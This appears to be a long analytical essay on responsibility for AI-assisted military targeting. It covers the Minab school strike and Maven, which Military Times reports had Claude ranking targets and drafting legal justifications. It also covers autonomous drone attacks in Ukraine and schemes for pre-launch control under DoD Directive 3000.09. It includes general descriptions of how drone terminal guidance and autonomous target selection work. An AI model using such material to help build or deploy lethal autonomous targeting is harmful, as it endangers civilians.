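Maven is a decision-support system that combines more than 150 kinds of data on one screen, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Military Times reports that it also classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes, according to Bloomberg's sources.

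Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, reportedly does part of this work. Military Times describes it as ranking targets by strategic importance and drafting a legal justification for each strike. No published account shows whether Claude produced anything about the school. The drafting matters as much as the ranking, because a lawyer who receives a competent justification for attacking a Guard facility has to notice that the facility is a school, and a draft based on the old record would not show this.

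Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that Anthropic had demanded that the Pentagon not use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that the administration responded by calling the company a "supply chain risk". A program that ranks targets for people to approve is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, so Anthropic's restriction would not obviously have ruled out the use that Military Times describes.

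No published evidence shows that a machine independently chose the school. Somebody had classified the site as a military compound years earlier. It was entered into Maven with many other candidates, and Maven's output included it among the targets recommended for the first day. The software may still have affected the timing of the strike by moving the site up the list. Planners might otherwise have left the building for the second week, when outsiders would have had a chance to warn them. Only the Pentagon's records could show whether the software changed the site's ranking in this way.

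Maven's accuracy in recognising objects has little bearing on the Minab strike. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put it at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are two years old and concern a different task. Nobody needed software to find the building at Minab, because its location was already in the database. Image recognition would have helped if it had detected the football pitch inside the supposed naval facility.

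According to Bloomberg's sources, some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though nobody has explained why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract defines them.

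This is close to the case in which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say tracing fails, where users overrate a machine and its makers leave its proper use up to them. Palantir had people in CENTCOM's headquarters, some of them former senior officials, to keep the software running. Anyone there who wondered what Maven checked could probably have asked them.

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. Palantir may never have promised such a check before February, but the speed of the addition suggests that the Pentagon could have had one if it had asked.

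### Many reviewers and one record

Maven's recommendation still had to pass through people. The usual sequence, which the military calls the kill chain, includes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He was speaking about American practice in general and did not say who had approved this target or what that person had seen.

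Confidence that the site was military reportedly stayed high at every stage. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the reviewers seem to have relied on the same classification. Suppose that six people check a target in turn and that each has independent evidence which gives a 30 per cent chance of catching a mistake. The chance that all six miss it is

0.7^6 ≈ 0.12.

If six reviewers each used a separate source of evidence, they would catch about seven mistakes in eight. If all six relied on the same database entry and it was wrong, they would almost certainly all miss the mistake. Their signatures would look the same in both cases. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone, and reviewers who share a false record have even less chance of correcting each other.

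The person who gave the final approval therefore probably lacked information, one of the four conditions for control at the moment of attack. Time may also have been short. Nobody has reported that a superior prevented anyone from rejecting the site, and a refusal before launch would certainly have stopped the strike. The approver was better able to check the target than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, which had a minute and could hardly have checked anything. A recent satellite image of Minab existed, and someone with the authority to approve the strike presumably also had the authority to ask for it.

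There may have been another chance after the first explosion. A photograph caption in the Fox News report mentions two strikes about 40 minutes apart. Massie's list of the dead includes parents who had come for their children, which is consistent with such an interval, though they might also have come because of attacks elsewhere in the town. Other accounts mention two missiles but no gap. Cummings and Guerlain ran their experiment because the US Navy wanted a Tomahawk that an operator could redirect in flight. Nothing published suggests that anyone tried to divert the second missile, and an operator who still believed that the building was a naval headquarters would have had no reason to.

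### One target every 86 seconds

More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours means, on average, at least one every

86,400 seconds / 1,000 = 86.4 seconds.

Many people can review different targets at the same time, so an average of one target every 86 seconds does not mean that each target got only 86 seconds of review. Thirty minutes for each of 1,000 targets comes to 500 hours of work. To finish in one day, about 21 people would have to be working at any moment, which takes 63 people on eight-hour shifts. If six kinds of specialist each needed half an hour per target, the work would need 125 people at any moment for one day, or 25 for five days, which an armed force of more than a million people could supply.

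The rate of strikes also doesn't show how long staff had to review each target, because they prepare many targets long before a war. The Minab site had been in the database for years. If CENTCOM's staff approved the first day's targets over five days, they approved one about every seven minutes, and some of those approvals would have confirmed careful work that others had done earlier without time pressure. How long anyone spent reviewing the school is not public, and it could have been eleven seconds or an hour of careful work using the wrong file.

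Early preparation gives reviewers more time, but the records may go out of date before they are used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a military building has a 1 in 200 chance each year of passing into civilian use. Among 1,000 records last checked a year ago, about five would now describe civilian buildings, and after five years without a check the number would be about 25. A hurried planner could deal with much of this problem by rechecking the records with the oldest checks first. If 200 records had not been checked for more than five years, spending half an hour on each would take 100 hours, or about a day for four people working round the clock.

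By the same arithmetic, CENTCOM's civilian-protection team of ten, working twelve hours a day, could have spent half an hour on each of 1,000 targets in just over four days. The one person left after the staff cuts would have needed six weeks. Planners who had only a few days could have had the original team check the whole list, but could at most have asked the remaining person for an opinion on a few difficult cases.

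### How the explanation changed

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources, but the White House publicly suggested that Iran was to blame. By 6 March, American military investigators thought it "likely" that their own forces had hit the school. Republic World's *Minab Bloodshed* (2026) quotes the president's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, as answering that the Iranian government was the one that "targets civilians and children". A few days later, President Donald Trump suggested that the missile might have been Iranian, since Tomahawks were "generic", but experts cited by NPR called this impossible.

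On 12 March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether the Maven software had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had checked it. Later that month, former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame because people had given the software outdated data. They are probably right about where the error began. But "humans" could mean the analyst who never updated the entry, the manager of the unconnected system, the officer who approved the strike or the defence secretary. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at CENTCOM, was only slightly more specific when she told a Washington audience that "a commander somewhere" would ultimately be held responsible.

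Trump came closer to an admission in June. Reader Supported News' *Four Months After the Horrific Iran School Bombing* quotes him as saying, "Mistakes are made. The war is nasty." On 14 July he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. By then, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry considered it nearly complete.

On 17 September, the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, though news outlets differ on which one. Hindustan Times quotes the mission on "launching indiscriminate attacks", while EconoTimes quotes a finding about "making a civilian object the object of an attack". According to Reuters, the mission thought the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly.

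Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and Bloomberg's sources describe a staff that felt sure of the target. The mission's account is compatible with Bloomberg's if the mission was judging the United States as a whole. A government that attacks a target on the basis of a record it has not checked for years can hardly claim to be unaware that some records are wrong, even if each officer trusts the entry on the screen. To convict one of those officers, a prosecutor would have to show what that officer knew, and the high confidence in the classification would help the defence. The mission's report is not binding, but prosecutors could use its evidence.

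On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired general and former CENTCOM commander, said he believed a human had made the final decision and AI had helped with targeting. This was his own assessment, and EconoTimes notes that the Pentagon had not published its findings. His remark is consistent with Cooper's assurance in March and everything else publicly known, but it does not help the families find out who decided. Wu's idea that a human in the loop provides someone to blame fits these statements only loosely, because officials have said that such a person exists but have not named them.

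### No report and no punishment by December

Hegseth announced a formal investigation on 13 March, led by a general from outside CENTCOM, and promised to share the truth "when we have it". The investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

A separate damage assessment stalled. CNN reported in July that the military had finished the first two phases within a week and confirmed that American forces had hit the school, but that the Pentagon had never authorised the third phase, which was meant to establish why they hit it. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays these details. The Defense Intelligence Agency usually carries out the third phase. According to CNN's earlier sources, it had also supplied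 the outdated intelligence, so it would partly have been examining its own work.

Bloomberg reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, carried by The Straits Times, that Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon personnel in October that they meant to hold the investigation report until after the November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was still going on. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth on 8 October to demand answers. Mark Esper, a defense secretary in Trump's first term, said the country should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them.

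Members of Congress also tried to force publication through the annual defence bill. The House committee's version would give the Pentagon 30 days to send the committee the report once it is complete. The Pentagon could still delay, because it decides when the report is complete, and according to its own officials the report had been nearly finished for months. The clause as reported does not require the Pentagon to publish it.

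The elections passed, and by early December there was no public sign of a report, an admission of responsibility or any discipline for the strike. After the Kabul strike in 2021, a general accepted responsibility within three weeks. The military may have privately reprimanded somebody over Minab, as it did officers after Kunduz, but it has not said so.

The Army did finish its review of the drone attack that killed the six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. Their families received a report of nearly 400 pages, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The report is heavily redacted, and the unredacted parts recommend no discipline, although soldiers had complained that commanders ignored warnings. An army will usually find it easier to explain its own losses than its killing of children, but the Kuwait report shows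 that an account of those first two days could be released despite the continuing war and the need for secrecy.

### Who set the pace

Explanations that blame the approver, the database or the software do not address the administration's decision, made at a higher level, about the scale of the attack. Just Security argues that greater speed and scale, whether they come from commanders' pressure or from AI, clearly raise the risk of error. A version of the earlier targeting calculation shows why. Suppose that 1 per cent of the targets on a list are wrong. With 200 targets and reviewers who catch 60 per cent of the mistakes, fewer than one wrong strike goes ahead. With 1,000 targets and hurried reviewers who catch 5 per cent, between nine and ten do. The person who orders the larger attack increases the number of mistakes on the list and leaves reviewers less time to find them.

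The numbers are invented, and the larger attack would destroy far more real military targets. A slower campaign would not by itself have corrected the Minab record, which had been wrong through years of peace. A planner who approved ten targets a day could have trusted it just as fully. The pace helps explain why people skipped a check, but it is a weaker explanation for the error that made the check necessary.

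Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026) quotes Hegseth's promise at the start of the war to fight with "no stupid rules of engagement". TribLive asks whether the military had formally lowered its standard of certainty for targets or whether staff only understood that they should move faster. A formal change could be traced to whoever made it, but if staff were following an informal understanding, each planner would have to answer for going along with it.

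Congress came closest to holding a leader to account. After the November elections, Massie introduced eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth, covering matters from the legality of the war with Iran to attacks on boats in the Caribbean. In the fourth, Massie blamed the school strike on Hegseth's cuts to civilian protection, his dismissal of the military's top lawyers and his remarks about the rules, and accused him of having "effected the murder of civilians". The murder charge goes well beyond the evidence, since nobody has shown that Hegseth knew the site was a school. There is much better support for the narrower claim that he removed people whose job was to find such errors and then oversaw an attack in which they were needed.

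The next day the House voted 211 to 204 to send the articles to a committee, which effectively killed them. Massie was the only Republican to vote against the referral, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*. Trump called the outcome an "exoneration", according to The American Conservative's *Hegseth Survives Impeachment Effort*, though the House had not voted on any of the charges. On 3 December Hegseth was still in office and Trump was still defending him, according to Ya Libnan's *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Hormuz* (2026).

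Hegseth dismissed the charges as policy disagreements, and many House Republicans said he shouldn't be blamed for setbacks in the war. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, objected instead in Hindustan Times' *Hegseth Survives Impeachment Effort in House* that making Hegseth "the scapegoat" lets Congress and Trump avoid responsibility. Hegseth had far more control than the operators in Elish's cases, so he is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. But Davidson was right that Hegseth did not act alone, since the president took the country to war and his administration demanded an overwhelming first day.

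## Drones in Ukraine that attack without a radio link

After the Minab strike, American officials could at least assure the public that people make the final decision to fire. In Ukraine, many drones complete their attacks without radio contact. By 2026 the Russian and Ukrainian armies were also testing drones that select their own targets. The last person able to change the outcome of such an attack may be whoever launched the drone.

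### How terminal guidance works

The operator of a small attack drone normally steers it by watching video from its camera, and both the video and the steering commands travel by radio. Jamming tends to be worst near the target because soldiers put jammers beside the things they want to protect. A drone close to the ground can also lose its signal behind a hill. Terminal guidance is software on the drone that finishes the attack when the signal is lost.

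1. The operator flies the drone to the area and searches it by video.
2. The operator picks out an object, such as a truck, and locks on to it. The software stores what the truck looks like.
3. Jamming cuts the link. The operator's screen goes blank and commands no longer arrive.
4. The software finds the truck again in each new camera image and steers towards it until the drone hits.

Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that the operator's role often ends when the drone locks on to its target, hundreds of metres before impact. The operator can usually still steer the drone away while the radio link works, but nobody can once jamming cuts it. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds, which is long enough for a child to run up to a targeted truck or for the software to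 confuse the truck with a similar one parked beside it.

Artillery crews have always had this problem, because they cannot recall a shell. The drone operator has at least seen this truck and chosen it. Up to lock-on, the operator may well have had three of the four conditions for control at the moment of attack, namely time, information and authority to refuse. The operator lacks only the fourth, a working way to stop the attack in the final seconds.

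The operator loses much more control when the drone also selects the target. The last chance to intervene comes earlier, at launch or when the software takes over during the flight. The operator also chooses an area and a type of target instead of one truck on a screen. If a truck that fits the description is carrying wounded soldiers, no person will have looked at it before the drone attacks.

Carey calls the requirement that a human approve every lethal attack "effectively dead". Human approval needs a radio link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and he thinks the war has undermined all three. One Ukrainian commander describes a belt about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal, and jamming is routine inside it. But most attacks there still begin with a person choosing the target. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, an officer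 in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told reporters, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal (2026), that his unit's drones lock on, track and guide themselves over the last metres but do not choose targets without an operator. Jamming has mainly removed the operator's chance to call off an attack after lock-on.

Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, so the operator can watch until impact. The cable adds weight and can snag, but where it would work, an army that sends a drone without any link to its operator is choosing to do so, even if radio is jammed.

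### The ten drones near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026 *New Scientist* published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, that Ukrainian forces had used ten quadcopters in what he called "Terminator" mode about two years earlier. The drones were sent to search a section of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom (2026), they flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to full autonomy. Nobody received video or could intervene, and the drones were to attack everything their recognition software found in the area. Piloted drones then inspected the ground. Kokhanovskyy said the result was a couple of soldiers and one truck.

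The evidence for this is weak. There is no video of the attack, and the account comes from a developer with an interest in the technology. The later inspection could show that soldiers were dead, but not necessarily what had killed them, because artillery and ordinary drones were also killing people on that front. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Kyiv has not confirmed the test. The evidence is much weaker than the headline reproduced in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) suggests. Kokhanovskyy's story is plausible, since the parts existed in 2024, but nobody outside Ukraine's forces seems to have been able to check it.

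The published accounts do not name a commander who ordered the test. Kokhanovskyy said the technology had not spread because the defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. If the ban already applied in 2024, whoever broke it or granted an exception would be the obvious person to hold responsible. Kokhanovskyy also said the government was discussing a looser rule with manufacturers.

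The instruction to attack everything also matters more than the missing radio link, because an area at the front with no civilians may still contain soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and the law of war forbids attacking them. A pilot watching video might notice raised hands. If the software recognised only people and vehicles, whoever chose the mode had decided in advance that the drone would attack soldiers even if they were surrendering.

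### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. An explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. *The New York Times* reported in August that software had guided the drone without an operator. *NYT* (2026), by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, summarises the evidence. Ukrainian investigators said that the drones had cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator. About six had flown together, and none had transmitted a radio signal. The drones contained Jetson Orin minicomputers, made by the American company Nvidia, with unencrypted images of the terrain and code that showed what kinds of target the drone could recognise.

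On this account, an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and the software was to select the exact point of impact once the drone got close. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that developers had trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby without reaching the tanks.

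This case is better documented than the one near Chasiv Yar. Three people certainly died, reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But Ukrainian officials supplied most of the evidence, and the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The missing antenna shows only that nobody steered the drone by radio, which is also true of a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates. The camera and terrain images might have been used only for navigation. The evidence for autonomous target selection therefore depends on the recognition code, which outsiders know only from the Ukrainian experts' description.

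Neither Meduza nor The Insider names a Russian operator, commander or unit. The Insider names the dead, and both outlets name Nvidia as the manufacturer of a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia, which is far removed from the decision to attack a petrol station, told the *Times* that it does not sell the part in Russia and cannot track every resale.

The decision to attack a place where civilians buy fuel had more to do with the deaths than the software did. A skilled pilot with a perfect video link could have killed more people by aiming at the same propane tanks. An army may lawfully attack fuel that the enemy's forces use, but it must still weigh the danger to customers, and the reports do not include Russia's reason for choosing this station. Without a radio link, nobody could call off the attack on seeing people at the pumps, but a person had still chosen the target.

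Small Wars Journal warns that autonomous drones may leave no operator logs or video, which would make violations harder to investigate. The drones in Zaporizhzhia, though, left stored images and target categories, which a radio-controlled drone might not have left. These are a partial record of what people decided before launch, but they do not identify those people.

Like Russia, Ukraine is running such trials. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in July that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from these tests.

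### A map with permissions

If nobody can intervene after launch, one response is to hold people responsible for the choices they make beforehand. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, defends a version of this for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Soldiers who see a white van can miss a real threat or kill an innocent driver, and reducing one risk increases the other. Santoro thinks leaders should decide how to balance these risks in advance, through doctrine and design, because an operator under fire will balance them inconsistently. He thinks operators should instead watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong.

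He is right that an operator who has only the system's own data can rarely do better than the system. But he assumes that the useful evidence exists beforehand. A soldier who sees children climb out of the van has learned something that a threshold set in advance could account for only if the designers had thought of it and the drone's camera could detect it.

Under Carey's more detailed scheme, each drone would have a certified rating for how well it can carry out each "program", meaning the targets it may attack, the rules it follows and how much it does without a person. Carey does not say who would issue the ratings. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells and classify each by risk. A cell's classification would determine the rating a drone needs to attack there by itself and how long it may do so. The drone would carry the map and a clock, so it could change its behaviour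 at a boundary without receiving a signal. If its permission expired, it would switch to its most restrictive mode.

Armies already do something similar when they mark no-fire areas or open "kill boxes" in which pilots may attack more freely for a limited period. A captain on an Aegis warship can likewise set rules for automatic fire before a threat arrives. Carey would add the drone's degree of autonomy to the map.

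This example, with invented ratings and times, shows how the permissions would work. A commander sends a drone to find armoured vehicles. Testers have rated the drone 3 on a scale of 1 to 5 for attacking such vehicles on its own.

| Cell | Rating needed to attack alone | What this drone may do |
|---|---|---|
| Village | 4 | Fly over, and attack only a target that a person selects over a working link |
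| Empty field | 2 | Find and attack armoured vehicles by itself from 14:00 to 14:30 |
| Hospital and the streets around it | 5 | The same as in the village |

At 14:04 the drone passes over the village and its software detects an armoured vehicle beside a barn. Jamming has cut the radio link, so the drone can't get an operator's approval to attack and flies on. At 14:08 it crosses into the field, switches to a mode that allows it to attack without approval, and finds a second vehicle. If that vehicle drives off towards the hospital, the drone must break off at the field's boundary. If it finds nothing by 14:30, it may no longer attack without approval, even over the empty field.

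The commander has given up a real target in the village to protect the people living there. An earlier decision changed what happened at 14:04 without anyone having to press a button then. The rule would have to apply to the target's position as well as the drone's, or a drone over the field could fire at something parked outside the hospital.

If the drone destroyed a farmer's tractor in the field, investigators could ask who had classified the cell, whether the rating was honest and whether the military need justified the risk. Carey thinks they could answer these questions because every boundary would have an author, a time and an expiry. They could then assign responsibility, though a commander who had honestly believed the field was empty would rarely be convicted.

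### Extending a will and offloading it

Wood (2026) defends control before launch on philosophical grounds. He distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out a person's decision, from "will-offloading" systems, which people allow to decide for them. A drone sent to destroy tanks in a place its user has studied extends the user's will, even if nobody can contact it. Software that recommends targets to an officer may be will-offloading, because she can defer to it instead of using her own judgment.

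Wood's main example is a weapon that recognises tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer. A competent user keeps it away from building sites and farms, or sends it at night when farmers are at home. If it attacks the first heavy vehicle it detects, its chance of hitting the wrong one is 1 in 21 in a field with twenty tanks and one tractor, and 20 in 21 beside a building site with one tank and twenty bulldozers. The weapon is the same in both places, so the difference in risk comes almost entirely from where the user sends it.

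Other limits narrow the possible outcomes further. A drone with a five-mile range cannot reach a city fifty miles away, and one carrying a single grenade cannot bring down a block of flats. The user can also require several sensors to agree before an attack, or set the drone to shut down after an hour. Wood compares using such a drone to throwing a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier cannot control where each fragment goes and knows that a civilian might be inside, yet nobody would deny that the soldier controls the grenade.

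The distinction reverses the usual ranking of these systems. An officer who approves names from Lavender's list is in the loop, and an anti-tank drone over an empty field has nobody in the loop, but the drone's user may have made the more considered decision. Wood argues this persuasively, and most people who insist on a human in the loop overlook it. He does not claim that every decision-support system offloads the will or that every autonomous weapon is acceptable. He rules out weapons that keep learning in the field, and he assumes that users act in good faith.

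Wood's idea of control is sometimes too generous. He argues that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is merely using it negligently. But he also says that a user has meaningful control only if they know a system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. The person firing into the air has no idea where the bullets will land, so it is hard to see how both statements can be true. Under the first, almost anyone who launches a weapon has control, and a commander could claim it without having studied the system. Wood needs the second, stricter statement for the distinction to separate good deployments from careless ones.

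### The moral gambit

Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher at Oxford, and Alexander Blanchard doubt that users of autonomous weapons can foresee enough to be fairly blamed for the outcome. They hold that blame is fair only if a person intended the outcome, helped cause it, understood what might follow and had a choice. Autonomous weapons make these conditions hard to meet because nobody can predict every situation a weapon will meet or how it will respond. For example, a commander may intend only to destroy a tank, but the software may mistake a school bus for one.

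Taddeo and Blanchard propose that people can close this gap by taking a "moral gambit". Someone who takes this gambit decides to use the weapon knowing that it may do something unforeseen, hopes that it will not, and accepts in advance that they will deserve the blame if it does. They must accept this responsibility personally and voluntarily, so nobody can order them to take it on, and it does not come automatically with a rank. Their institution owes them systems that people can interpret, good information about how those systems fail, and audits.

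Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons. With weapons meant to kill people, a commander would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack, so nobody may gamble on whether a weapon will recognise them. Enemy soldiers may have given up their immunity, but only to deliberate attacks within the rules, and Taddeo and Blanchard argue that this does not include deaths caused by a machine's unintended behaviour.

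Wood would answer that grenades and artillery also kill people nobody meant to hit, so a ban on ever risking lives on an uncertain outcome would forbid most of modern war. Taddeo and Blanchard can reply that a shell's errors scatter around a point someone chose, whereas a classification error can send a drone to a different object. That difference is real, but it is one of degree, since a drone confined to an empty field may threaten fewer bystanders than a shell that lands near a village.

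Their distinction between lethal and non-lethal weapons is also awkward. They define a weapon by its purpose, so one meant to destroy equipment can count as non-lethal. A drone sent against propane tanks might qualify, even though the one in Zaporizhzhia killed three people. In practice, the target's surroundings matter more than the weapon's purpose, because they also require users to reduce the risk of deaths to the lowest possible level. An attack on a petrol station in a city could hardly meet that standard, so they would presumably condemn the one in Zaporizhzhia anyway.

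Accepting responsibility in advance may also have few consequences for the commander. General McKenzie accepted full responsibility for the Kabul strike, and no punishment followed. A junior officer who declines the gambit might face worse consequences than a general who accepts it and whose strike goes wrong. The proposal clarifies what an honest commander should think before launching, but somebody else has to impose consequences afterwards.

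### Old maps, drifting drones and people who move

Carey's map would not have protected the Minab school if its makers had used the same database as the Americans. They would have marked the school as a naval headquarters, and a perfectly accurate drone would have destroyed it. Carey acknowledges that getting the classifications right, and keeping them right as the battle moves, is "the real work". His scheme would record who drew the boundary and when, which would make an old classification easy to spot if someone checked, but it would not make anyone check.

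Even with an accurate map, the drone can miscalculate its position. Without satellite signals, it estimates its position from its own movements, and small errors accumulate. Suppose the accumulated error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 metres. If the drone's estimate puts it 100 metres inside the edge of the field, it will be outside the field about once in 44 flights. To reduce that to once in a thousand, it would have to stay 155 metres inside by its own estimate. A square field one kilometre across would then lose more than half its usable area.

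Carey answers that engineers can measure drift, so a drone whose position is too uncertain for a given cell should not be certified to act alone there. This is sound but incomplete. Engineers can also correct drift by comparing the camera's view with stored images of the ground, as the drones in Zaporizhzhia reportedly did. But snow or a month of shelling can change how the ground looks, and the errors would be largest where the fighting had been heaviest.

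People are harder to deal with than drift, because they move without telling anyone. Someone on foot covers about 1.4 metres a second. If the commander last saw the field empty at 14:00 and the permission runs for thirty minutes, anyone who was then within

1.4 × 1,800 ≈ 2,500 metres

could have walked into it by the end. With a five-minute permission, the distance is 420 metres. A family in a car could come from much farther away. A field is therefore safe for half an hour only if the commander also knows about the roads and villages around it, or if the drone can recognise civilians well enough to hold fire when they appear. Recognising a tank is a much easier task than telling a civilian from a soldier, so the scheme suits weapons aimed at armoured vehicles far better than weapons aimed at people.

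Smaller cells and shorter permissions would reduce the danger, but officers would have more decisions to make. A sector ten kilometres square contains 1,600 cells if each is 250 metres across. Renewing the permission for every cell each half hour would take 3,200 decisions an hour. Twenty officers sharing the work would have about 22 seconds for each decision, roughly the time an Israeli officer reported spending on a name from Lavender. With cells a kilometre across and permissions lasting two hours, each officer would have 24 minutes per decision, but a person can walk across the entire sector in the two hours that a permission lasts.

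A commander could leave most cells closed. Carey expects software to draft the maps eventually, and he would welcome that as long as people make the final designation. He thinks they can keep the number of cells low enough to review each one properly. They can, but a commander who wants more targets will push for more open cells, and an officer approving a software-drafted map is then doing the same job as one approving software-drafted targets.

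### Signing for a rating

The commander must also trust the drone's certified rating, which may be the hardest part to check. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a drone attacks fewer than one in a thousand of the civilian vehicles it meets, testers would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake. The test conditions would also have to resemble those in which the commander means to use the drone, because one that passed on a dry range in August may do much worse over wet snow with smoke in the air.

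Software changes faster than anyone can repeat such trials. Small Wars Journal points out that military institutions write rules for a piece of equipment when they buy it, but a drone may receive an update a week later that greatly expands what it can do. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* adds that certification means even less if a weapon keeps learning after testers have approved it, and that an enemy can deliberately feed it misleading data. The drones in the two Ukrainian cases are not known to keep learning in this way, but an enemy can also try to deceive a fixed program, for example by painting tanks to look like farm machinery.

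A commander in a dugout will not have the test data, and probably could not evaluate it if she did. She sees a rating of 3, and may have no better reason to trust it than the West Point cadets had to trust "tested" advice. If the rating is wrong, she is likely to become a moral crumple zone for the laboratory that issued it, because her signature is on the map. Santoro's graded accountability would help because it requires investigators to look beyond the signature, and it distinguishes an engineer who ignored a known failure from one who followed the rules in good faith.

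### When control before launch is real

The four conditions for control at the moment of attack can be applied at the planning stage instead. The person who sets the limits needs enough time to set each one. She needs recent evidence about the place and an honest description of how the weapon fails there, including the bulldozers it cannot recognise. She must be free to leave a cell closed when her superiors want it open. The drone must also stay within the boundary, a requirement that replaces a working way to stop the attack.

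Where all of this holds, a commander has real control before launch, and this can be better than approving a strike in its last few seconds. A commander who has watched a field for an hour, knows that the drone mistakes tractors for tanks and sends it out at night for ten minutes has more influence over who dies than an operator who gets twenty seconds with a blurred image. She has already excluded most of the ways the drone could kill a civilian, even though nobody has operational control, as defined, once it is out of contact.

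Without those conditions, signing the map becomes another formality. The officer receives cells that software has drafted and a rating she cannot question, and she would sign even if half the cells were wrong. Carey complains that quick approvals amount to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". His own scheme could do the same a few hours earlier, and could be more misleading, because a dated map looks more like evidence of deliberation than a button press does.

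An army could test how well a commander's staff check the draft map. Before a sortie, inspectors could add known mistakes, such as a clinic marked as a warehouse, and count how many the staff correct. If the staff find only one in twenty, the signatures on the map are mostly a formality. If they notice mislabeled clinics but can't tell a bad rating from a good one, the army should ask the people who issued the rating to sign for it.

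## The American rule on human judgment over weapons

The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons also puts most human control before launch. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from 2012. Its central requirement is that weapon designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop", although American officials often assure the public that a human is always in the loop.

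### What the 2023 directive requires

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it, and it still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and could stop it. A drone that locks on to one truck chosen by its operator would therefore be semi-autonomous, even if it then lost its radio link. Wood's tank-hunting weapon would be autonomous even over an empty field, because its user has chosen only a type of target.

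The directive forbids neither category. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office behind the update and co-wrote the aircraft-identification survey, as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Most autonomous weapons must pass two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before the armed forces put them into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must both approve at each review, as must the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

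Before development, reviewers check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps attacks within the time and area that commanders intend, and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. Before fielding, they check that tests and training have confirmed this, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that someone will watch for changes in the weapon's data, surroundings or use. The weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms or intended targets later change substantially.

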